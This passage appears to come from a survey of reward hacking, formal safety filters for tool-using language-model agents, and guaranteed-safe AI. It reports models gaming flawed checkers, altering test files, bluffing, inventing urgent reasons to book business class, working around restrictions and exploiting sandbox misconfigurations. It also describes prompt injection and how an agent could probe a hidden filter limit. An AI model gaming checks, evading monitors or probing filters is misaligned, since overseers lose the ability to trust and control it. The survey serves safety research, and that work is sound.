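### Errors that many tasks share

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, kept the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many questions shared the same error. They trained a tiny model (101,706 parameters) on 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. That wrong answer was different for every question in some runs, and the same for several or all questions in others.

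Before training, about 13% of the answers that passed the checker were wrong. When each question had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model answered 97.4% of questions correctly. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs, and the model answered 84.0% of questions correctly. With learning steps three times as large, the share rose 60 percentage points above its starting level when all questions shared a wrong answer, but still fell when each had its own.

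Li and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all the questions share. If the checker accepts a wrong answer to one question and rejects it on the other 63, training on those 63 makes the answer less likely on every question. If the checker accepts it on every question, no training makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared.

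This affects which errors are worth fixing. The researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the shared error gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing the isolated ones gave 90.9%. With larger learning steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so someone watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

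The same explanation may account for the clearest case of models not learning to exploit a flawed checker. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks. One version of each model trained with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other with a stricter set of about 105 per task. In the main model, reward during training was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.2 points.

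The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow in any of the three models, even when Zhang doubled the training length. In the main model, about half of these programs were actually wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests. The models made the same kinds of mistake before training, so the weak tests mostly rewarded existing errors. Each weak set of tests accepted wrong programs for its own task, which would make the errors what Li and colleagues call isolated. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and haven't measured it in Zhang's models.

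Zhang could also predict which tasks would have more errors. Sixteen programs per task, written by the model before training, were enough to estimate how often the tests for that task would accept wrong code. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the later errors.

### Finding the error or finding the answer

Training can reinforce an error only if the model produces it. One model in Egashira and colleagues' experiments never wrote keyword B during training and learned almost as if the checker had no flaw. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a weak model lost only 0.017 to the sufficiency checker. After more preparatory training, it lost 0.087 because it had become good enough to exploit the flaw.

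Models that don't discover how to cheat on their own can learn it from examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an arithmetic game in which a model can alter the test file that scores it, which is closer to bypassing the checker than to exploiting a blind spot in it. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

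More effort on a problem can also lead a model to a flaw in the checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 puzzles that required working out a general rule from examples, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the answer gave the right label for each example, so a model could pass by listing each train's name and label. To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and tested the answer again, since only a general rule would still work.

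OpenAI's GPT-5 mini took this shortcut on none of the puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at its medium setting and more than 80 at its highest. It was also better at the real task at the highest setting, solving 44% of the hardest puzzles compared with 8% at the lowest. Models without this kind of training never took the shortcut. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-5, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of an open model with 7 billion parameters. The copy trained with the flawed checker began to take the shortcut around step 250, while the copy whose checker renamed the objects didn't learn to take it.

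Yet models can be less likely to exploit a flawed checker when they are able to find the right answer. The full GPT-5 took the shortcut on only 4 puzzles, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it on 368. GPT-5 solved half of the hardest puzzles and nano solved 3%, so nano had far fewer chances to earn the reward with a correct answer.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a threshold for a similar choice. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if the input works. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check, because tests can't show that a program has no bugs. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff. If the model finds a working input with probability p, the honest answer pays more on average when

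pr / b > 1.

With r = 1 and b = 0.5, a model that finds the bug in 40% of its attempts does better by bluffing, while one that finds it in 60% does better by looking for it. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing. In a logic-puzzle version of the task, the researchers first trained a model to produce better proofs, which raised its success rate p from 0.66 to 0.77. The improved model then stayed honest in all three runs at a payment where the original had stayed honest in none of three.

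Increasing the reward for honest answers helps only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, two models that judged programs labeled about half of the correct ones as buggy.

These results come mostly from small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds more exploitation in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in the related DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks, but this is evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning rather than model size.

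The reassuring part of the evidence on capability also applies less to filters than to checkers. A model that can answer every question correctly gains nothing from a checker's errors, because a right answer already earns the full reward. But a cleaner that is perfect at safe cleaning can still gain from a filter's errors, because opening the gate would let it collect more dust.

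## How well does the split work for language-model agents that use tools?

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "cancel reservation RES123", and an ordinary program carries it out. An airline's customer-service agent might have tools for looking up bookings, cancelling them and paying refunds. The split suits such agents well because the model is the proposer and the program that runs the tools is the executor. A filter between them can check each call, or a whole plan, before anything changes. This works only if the agent has no other route to the tools.

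Unlike the rules for a cart or a drone, the rules for these agents usually come from a policy that a company wrote for its staff. Many concern the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking, so the filter has to keep a record of earlier calls as part of the state. There is rarely a fallback manoeuvre like braking, so the system normally does nothing or hands the case to a person. Doing nothing is usually safe, but it can leave a customer with a cancelled flight and no replacement.

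### One plan in Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's plan before the first tool call, then checks each call again as the agent makes it. In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel a flight reservation. The airline's policy, somewhat simplified, allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip.

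Before the system is used, a language model drafts a formal version of each rule, and people check and correct it. The formal version of the first rule requires that, before every cancellation, a call to the flown-status tool has confirmed that no flight on that reservation has been flown. Each tool also has a contract, as in *ToolGate*. For example, a payment tool might have the precondition that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number.

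A language model then writes a plan in a small programming language. Its first draft is:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. Cancel if the answer is 24 or less. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.

Soteria translates the plan into logical statements for Dafny, an automated program verifier. Let Σ describe everything that could be true when the plan reaches a given step, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the conditions on the branches that lead out of it. Dafny has to prove three properties:

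- Tool contracts: if the plan takes a branch with condition g and calls a tool with precondition P, then Σ ∧ g implies P.
- Progress: Σ implies g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ …, so the plan always has a branch to take. Every step must also be reachable.
- Policy compliance: every path through the plan satisfies every rule. Dafny reasons about a log of the calls on each path, with their order, inputs and results, and checks the rules against it at the end of the path. Plans can't contain loops.

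The draft passes the progress check, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. It fails the policy check, because the path that cancels the reservation contains no flown-status call, so the first rule can't hold. Soteria returns this error to the planning model, which adds the missing call and resubmits the plan. The model can retry up to eight times. Retrying doesn't weaken the policy check, because a plan that breaks a formal rule fails the proof every time.

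A language model chooses the actual calls and may depart from a verified plan, so the plan alone doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Soteria therefore has a run-time monitor that checks each proposed call together with the calls already made, and blocks it if the sequence would break a rule. If the model tries to cancel before checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step. The model can then check the status and propose the cancellation again. If a tool returns a result that breaks its contract, the run ends, because the proof relied on that contract.

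Normally the model is given the plan as a list of remaining steps and can make other tool calls that don't break a rule. For example, if the customer also asks about reservation RES456, the model can look it up. A stricter mode for high-stakes work allows only the plan's next step, so it would block that harmless lookup.

Checking the plan also helps with rules that blocking alone can't enforce. For example, one rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a write, but it can't make the agent read the file later. Dafny can prove that every path that completes the plan includes that read.

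### What the plan and the monitor each contribute

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service, and work with files and documents. With Soteria, agents built on four different language models never broke a formal rule. No alternative kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, completed the following shares of tasks:

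| Tasks | No filter, with or without violations | No filter, without violations | Soteria, without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The agent completed more of the airline and retail tasks with Soteria than without it. It completed fewer of the file tasks, but more than half of those it completed without Soteria involved a violation.

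The perfect compliance figure shows that the monitor worked as designed. It is weaker evidence that the formulas captured the policy, because the test counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

One of their examples shows how a formula can fall short. An agent without a filter upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, since the policy lets customers cancel business-class bookings. They call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation, but only because the agent hadn't checked whether the customer had flown. The formula for eligibility requires only that an earlier lookup showed a business-class booking. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and confirmed that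 the customer hadn't flown would satisfy both cancellation rules. Because the monitor would permit each step, a learner rewarded for satisfying customers could come to rely on this workaround.

He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. On the airline tasks, agents using GPT-5.4 mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan, 10 times with a verified plan, and 12 times with plans built from ready-made, verified procedures such as "cancel" and "refund". Adding the monitor brought the number to zero. Success rose at each stage, from 44% to 46%, 50% and finally 60%. The verified plan therefore mainly helped agents finish their work, and the guarantee came from the monitor.

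The gain in success is less certain with weaker models. When He and colleagues ran the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4 mini and fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without a verified plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Planning can also raise costs. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a filter, because Soteria replans at every turn of the conversation. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria reduced their cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

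### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

An attacker can also hide instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. A filter that checks only whether the agent is allowed to send email won't detect that an attacker chose the message.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from affecting which steps an agent takes. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. One language model reads only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the report. Ordinary code runs the program, using a second model, which has no tools, to read the email and return an address. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the agent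 doesn't carry it out, because the program has no step that deletes files and the model that wrote it never reads the email.

The email can still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before each tool call. A policy might stop the agent from sending a confidential report to an address that came from an email, or require the user's approval first.

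*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) reports that CaMeL achieved provable guarantees on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. An agent without the protection completed 84%. CaMeL also used more than twice as many tokens, and someone has to write the policies. Some requests, such as "do whatever Bob's email asks", don't fit the design because the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

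*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) later extended the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A trusted model wrote a plan, with all its conditional branches, before the agent looked at the screen, so injected text couldn't add a step. But an attacker could still change what appeared on the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch of the approved plan.

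### What agents do after a denial

Agents can still fail to complete tasks safely when a filter blocks most of their harmful calls. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey gives most of the field's main findings its lowest certainty rating.

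Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether it helps to tell an agent why the filter refused a call. They wrote the filter's rules in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code deciding each call agrees with the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history of calls. The filter refuses a call if information that a rule needs is missing.

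Five Qwen language models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks with no filter, with a filter that returned only a denial, and with a filter that returned a denial and an explanation. Each explanation included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Sankar and colleagues counted a recovery when an agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action.

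| | No filter | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Recoveries | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the filter and none with it. Compared with bare denials, explanations made agents less likely to repeat a blocked call, and agents recovered significantly more often (p = 0.02). Task success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% with bare denials, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Compared with having no filter, bare denials significantly reduced task success (p = 0.007), while the smaller reduction with explanations could be chance (p = 0.21).

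The 9.1% recovery rate is lower than it might be because many of the denied actions should never go ahead, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The largest model scored 71.2% when denials came with explanations and 75.9% when they didn't, but the explanations probably didn't cause the difference. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only without explanations, it received no denials when explanations were enabled, so it never saw an explanation.

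A filter can propose a correction instead of explaining a denial, much as action projection does for a robot. Suppose 60 units of a 100-unit budget are already spent and the agent proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, a search can change the figure to 40 and prove that the rules allow it. Sankar and colleagues applied such a search to 252 denials caused by bad input values. It found a provably allowed correction for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the tests, so its effect on the agents is unknown.

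Explanations may matter more when an attack contaminates a legitimate task. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label each proposed action "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" label comes with an explanation of the problem, so that the agent can drop the harmful part of its plan and keep the rest. Compared with unfiltered agents, this reduced the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised success at the legitimate tasks from 28.45% to 68.60%.

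The paper also compared this filter, which gives detailed explanations, with an earlier one that gave only a general hint to try safer tools. When attackers hid instructions in tool results, an agent built on Qwen3-32B completed 62% of the legitimate tasks with the explanations and 16% with the hint. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the explanations and 10% with the hint. The two filters used different models, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Both filters were learned, so neither offers a proof of safety.

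### Whether to reveal the reason

An explanation also shows the agent where the boundary lies. Guerin and Guerin designed KAIJU to withhold this information. Its filter requires the tool to be on a permitted list, compares the call's impact with a ceiling for the task, and checks with an outside service that the agent may use the specific resource. Reading has an impact of 0, writing 1 and deleting 2. If the ceiling is 1, the filter blocks a call to delete a file, but the planning model receives only a generic error, which doesn't show whether the call was blocked or failed for another reason. Guerin and Guerin cite a study in which attackers who adapted to 12 model-level defences broke all of them, with success rates above 90%.

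An agent can still detect that a call failed when the reason is withheld. After a failure, KAIJU has a language model propose a replacement, which may use different inputs or another tool. Suppose a filter has a secret limit of up to €1,024 on each payment. An agent that learns only whether each payment went through could find the limit to within €1 in ten attempts, by halving the remaining range each time. Unrelated failures would slow this search without preventing it, and a cap on the number of denials would hinder it more.

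Guerin and Guerin tested KAIJU's speed and accuracy but didn't attack it, so the benefit of secrecy remains unmeasured. They also note that nobody has formally verified the filter's safety properties. The filter handles general-purpose tools such as the command line partly by matching patterns in the command.

Whether keeping the reasons for a denial secret is worth the drawbacks depends on the filter. In the customer-service tests, the agents already had the policy in their instructions, so an explanation revealed little. If the formal rules are correct and complete, an agent that knows them exactly still can't break them. Secrecy matters more when the filter makes errors. An agent that can see a learned filter's score can adjust a harmful proposal until it passes, and a message that identifies a forbidden pattern can help the agent avoid that pattern. A sensible compromise would be to name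 the missing requirement when the rule is public, withhold scores and detection patterns, and refer the case to a person after a few denials.

The LeanGuard tests offer limited evidence on whether explanations encourage exploitation. A language-model judge looked for breaches of the full written policy, including parts that the formal rules left out. It flagged 5.6% of episodes when denials came without explanations and 6.5% when they came with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). But nobody trained these models against the filter, and they saw its explanations only within a single conversation, whereas reinforcement learning would let a model adapt to them over thousands of conversations. The tests of Soteria and KAIJU have the same limitation.

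### A language model inside the filter

Formal rules apply to structured data, but users write requests in ordinary language and many tools return free text. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help apply formal rules to this text. In its example, a company's travel manual requires an agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat available.

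MENTOR turns the ordering rules into a shield, which blocks any call that would leave no way to finish the task within the rules. A separate constraint solver checks inputs such as the class of seat. The rules depend on whether the trip is urgent and how far it is. A language model called the labeler reads the user's request and records a trip from Toronto to Chicago, in business class, with no urgent reason. It later reads the distance tool's reply and labels it "500 km or more". Ordinary code then uses these labels to allow or block the call.

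This puts a learned part inside the filter. The formal method covers the step from labels to decisions, but not the step from text to labels. If the labeler mistakes a routine meeting for an urgent one, the code will apply the rules correctly to a false fact and may allow business class. The risk calculation of Wan and colleagues should therefore include the labeler's errors. An attacker who can write part of a tool's output might also be able to mislead the labeler.

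The design limits this exposure by letting the labeler choose only from a small, fixed set of labels for each free-text tool output. The labeler also takes the urgency of the trip from the user's request, before the agent makes its first call, so the agent can't relax the rule by claiming the trip is urgent. This precaution is useful because agents without a filter often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class.

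Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler makes the filter's behaviour more variable. In their tests, small commercial models labelled text well enough, but open-weight models struggled unless fine-tuned. The researchers ran each task five times and measured the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, MENTOR raised this share from 62% to 77% on a set of business operations and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the retail figure rose only from 23% to 26%.

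MENTOR normally explains its denials, but a small model, Llama 3.1, sometimes failed to act on the explanations. For such models, the filter can intervene during writing by setting to zero the probability of any word fragment that could lead only to a forbidden tool. This form of action masking raised Llama's results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% across four sets of tasks.

LeanGuard has a similar gap where a rule requires the customer's consent. Its proof covers whether a valid, unused record of consent exists, but not whether the conversation justified the record. In the tests, a language model produced these records by simulating a confirmation screen, and some of them were wrong.

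### Harm in the agent's words

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against attacks on agents in seven fields, including telecom, travel and medicine. The filter reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the researchers had let the agents read data but not change it. In telecom, where tasks rarely required changing data, the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

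A total of 289 attacks still succeeded with the filter in place, but the filter allowed no tool calls that changed anything in those attacks. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A filter on tool calls doesn't check what the agent tells the user.

Some checks can also apply to answers. In a pilot study for *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) used ordinary code to check whether an answer was present, had the right type and wasn't a tool's error message. A "who" question, for example, needed the name of a person or organisation. The agent used a model with 8 billion parameters and attempted five questions twice. Each question required it to link four facts. Without the checks, it answered correctly in none of its ten attempts. With them, it answered eight times and declined twice. When the researchers removed the step limit from the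 unchecked agents, every run repeated the same tool call until the model provider cut it off.

The second set of checked runs reproduced the first exactly, so the result comes from only five questions. The checked agent also had a rule against repeating an action, which may explain much of the improvement. Afoud and Wu do not claim a formal guarantee, and a false answer of the right type could pass their checks.

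Adding a planner made the checked agent much worse, and it answered correctly in only one of ten runs. In one case the agent had to find the son of an Italian explorer. An early step returned the wrong man, and a later step that relied on this result returned James Cook. Each result passed the checks because it was a name of the right type that appeared in a source. The system had no check on how the steps fit together, which Soteria's plan verification provides for the rules it covers.

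### Restrictions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. The restrictions included access controls on data and limits in a tool. The paper doesn't identify any of them as a formally verified filter, so the cases don't test a guarantee like Soteria's.

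Agents may also respond to restrictions differently in tests and in normal use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models as agents that encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted its performance, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. A violation rate from a benchmark may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

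Anthropic also uses a learned filter during its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system then blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In evaluations inside its sandbox, an isolated test environment, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but models exploited several mistakes in the sandbox's configuration.

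## Can the safety rules be specified and verified for an open-ended world?

The rules Soteria enforces cover reservations, orders and files. An AI that balanced a power grid or ran a hospital ward could cause harm in many more ways, and its filter would need rules about blackouts and injuries as well as tool calls. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a form of the split for such systems, and eventually for systems more intelligent than people.

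### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can audit.

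The AI is the proposer, and these parts together make up the filter. The verifier can check the whole AI before its release or each output during use. Neither check requires the AI to be interpretable.

A filter can enforce a rule about commands alone, such as "never exceed 20 centimetres per second", without a world model, but it needs one to enforce "never injure anyone" because it has to predict what each command will lead to.

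Each part can be more or less rigorous. These are some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues describe:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version | A very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Formal rules that an AI drafts and people audit | A complete encoding of everything people might want |
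| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier's evidence can be a proof certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) describes a typical certificate as proving that if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a stated range. For a hospital robot, A might be that its brakes work and it starts the day in the recoverable set, and B that it has hit someone by the evening. The certificate would prove that, given A, the probability of B is at most, say, one in a million.

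Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. Kleppmann (2025) makes this point about software in *Prediction*, noting that if a language model hallucinates part of a proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The certificate is about the world model, so errors in the model weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. These errors accumulate like the risks per decision calculated earlier. If ε is one in a million and the robot decides ten times a second, the guaranteed probability falls to 42% over a day. Engineers also have to estimate ε from evidence outside the proof, and an estimate made with one proposer may be too low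 for another.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple wrote his plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and became the programme's first director. He called the filter a gatekeeper. Frontier AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for proofs. After further training, a frontier model would also become the controller that the gatekeeper checks. If this controller failed verification, a backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over, as in a Simplex system.

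The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped to create a worldwide scientific consensus that AI with such guarantees could make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value. He argued that competitors would then have good reason to agree to use frontier AI only behind such safeguards.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without the programme's help. He also thought ARIA would probably have selected none of the teams competing for the money. ARIA decided to broaden its mathematical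 toolkit instead, and stated that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged".

Nora Ammann, the current director, gives a further reason in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). She says timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems that people choose to put behind it, but secure infrastructure also gives some protection against systems outside it.

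Neither reason shows that gatekeepers don't work. However, ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand before choosing a team for it, so the programme has not tested the original plan. Ammann still envisages a controller with a monitor and a backup as one application, but the first priority is cybersecurity. On *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of the £59 million programme, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system they verify.

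### How far verification has come for software

Software is a favourable case for verification because a program is already precisely defined. A proof about a program needs a model of the processor and the operating system, but not of patients or the weather.

Such proofs used to take years of expert effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. This is the OSS-Verify work described earlier, which started from fuzz tests. These tests feed a library many varied inputs to see whether any crash it.

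According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. They establish that each program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian-language news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While working on them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

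These proofs don't establish that the libraries work correctly. An image library could decode every photograph as a black square without crashing. Proving correctness requires a description of correct behaviour. Engineers had already published one as a standard for zlib, a compression format, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version follows it. Few activities outside computing have such a document.

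The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, which is easier to model than the widely used x86 family. Later that month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof of how a complete Linux program behaves on a 64-bit x86 processor. Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler.

Some researchers hope to replace learned components with verified code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy example in which a neural network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as Python code, and Dafny, the verifier that Soteria uses, proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Here too the specification was easy, because everyone agrees on what addition is.

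Making proofs easier to produce can strengthen the executor. Proofs could show that a filter's code applies its rule correctly, or that a sandbox has no memory error through which an agent could escape. Ammann cites an American defence programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

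### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any model of the physical world only approximates it. Its example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures from software bugs, but no proof covered the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

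Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people is to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need an accurate starting state. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

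Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. The verifier can also account for uncertainty about the model. Their definition of a guarantee therefore includes upper limits on the probability of harm, and even estimates of those limits, whereas much of Dickson's criticism targets claims of zero risk. But a weaker guarantee is less useful. Dickson notes that an estimate that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

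Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow, because a certificate has to cover every route to harm, while an AI carrying out a harmful plan needs only one and can correct its course along the way. An AI can also cause harm by accident, which doesn't require accurate predictions.

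Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, replied to Dickson's essay that physicists already have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena. Another commenter objected that engineers can't derive most of what they need from those laws, and that even predicting how water freezes under pressure takes experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

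### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, the designers would have to define harm. An example specification in Dalrymple's plan limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

This broader definition covers harms that nobody has listed, but the filter needs a more complete world model to apply it. If the vacuum cleaner pushes the child gate open and the toddler falls downstairs, the fall counts as a harm because the toddler would have been safe if the cleaner had stayed still. The filter can predict the fall only if its model includes the gate's hinge and the toddler's habits.

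Doing nothing can also be the wrong baseline for measuring harm. Suppose a power grid would black out without its controller. If a faulty controller causes a blackout, the resulting injuries may not count as harm, because the same people would have been hurt without the controller.

Harm from words is harder still to define. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and that a chatbot's developers can't know who will read an answer or what they will do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and that people will dispute borderline cases. Designers can measure something related instead, such as the number of complaints, but a measure that tracks harm in ordinary use may stop tracking it once an AI optimises against it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a strong optimiser may have to be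 highly accurate. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. This removes the incentive to keep optimising the specification, but not the incentive to exploit its gaps.

Even when only computers are involved, harm to others is harder to specify than correct behaviour. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. A proof can show that the program behaves as intended, but to rule out damage to the server, it would need a model of every system the program might contact.

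### Narrow domains and cautious models

One response is to choose problems that avoid these difficulties. For early applications, Dalrymple looked for systems that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose behaviour isn't too sensitive to the starting state. He also wanted an existing controller or predictor for comparison. His candidates included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. These criteria exclude most of Dickson's examples.

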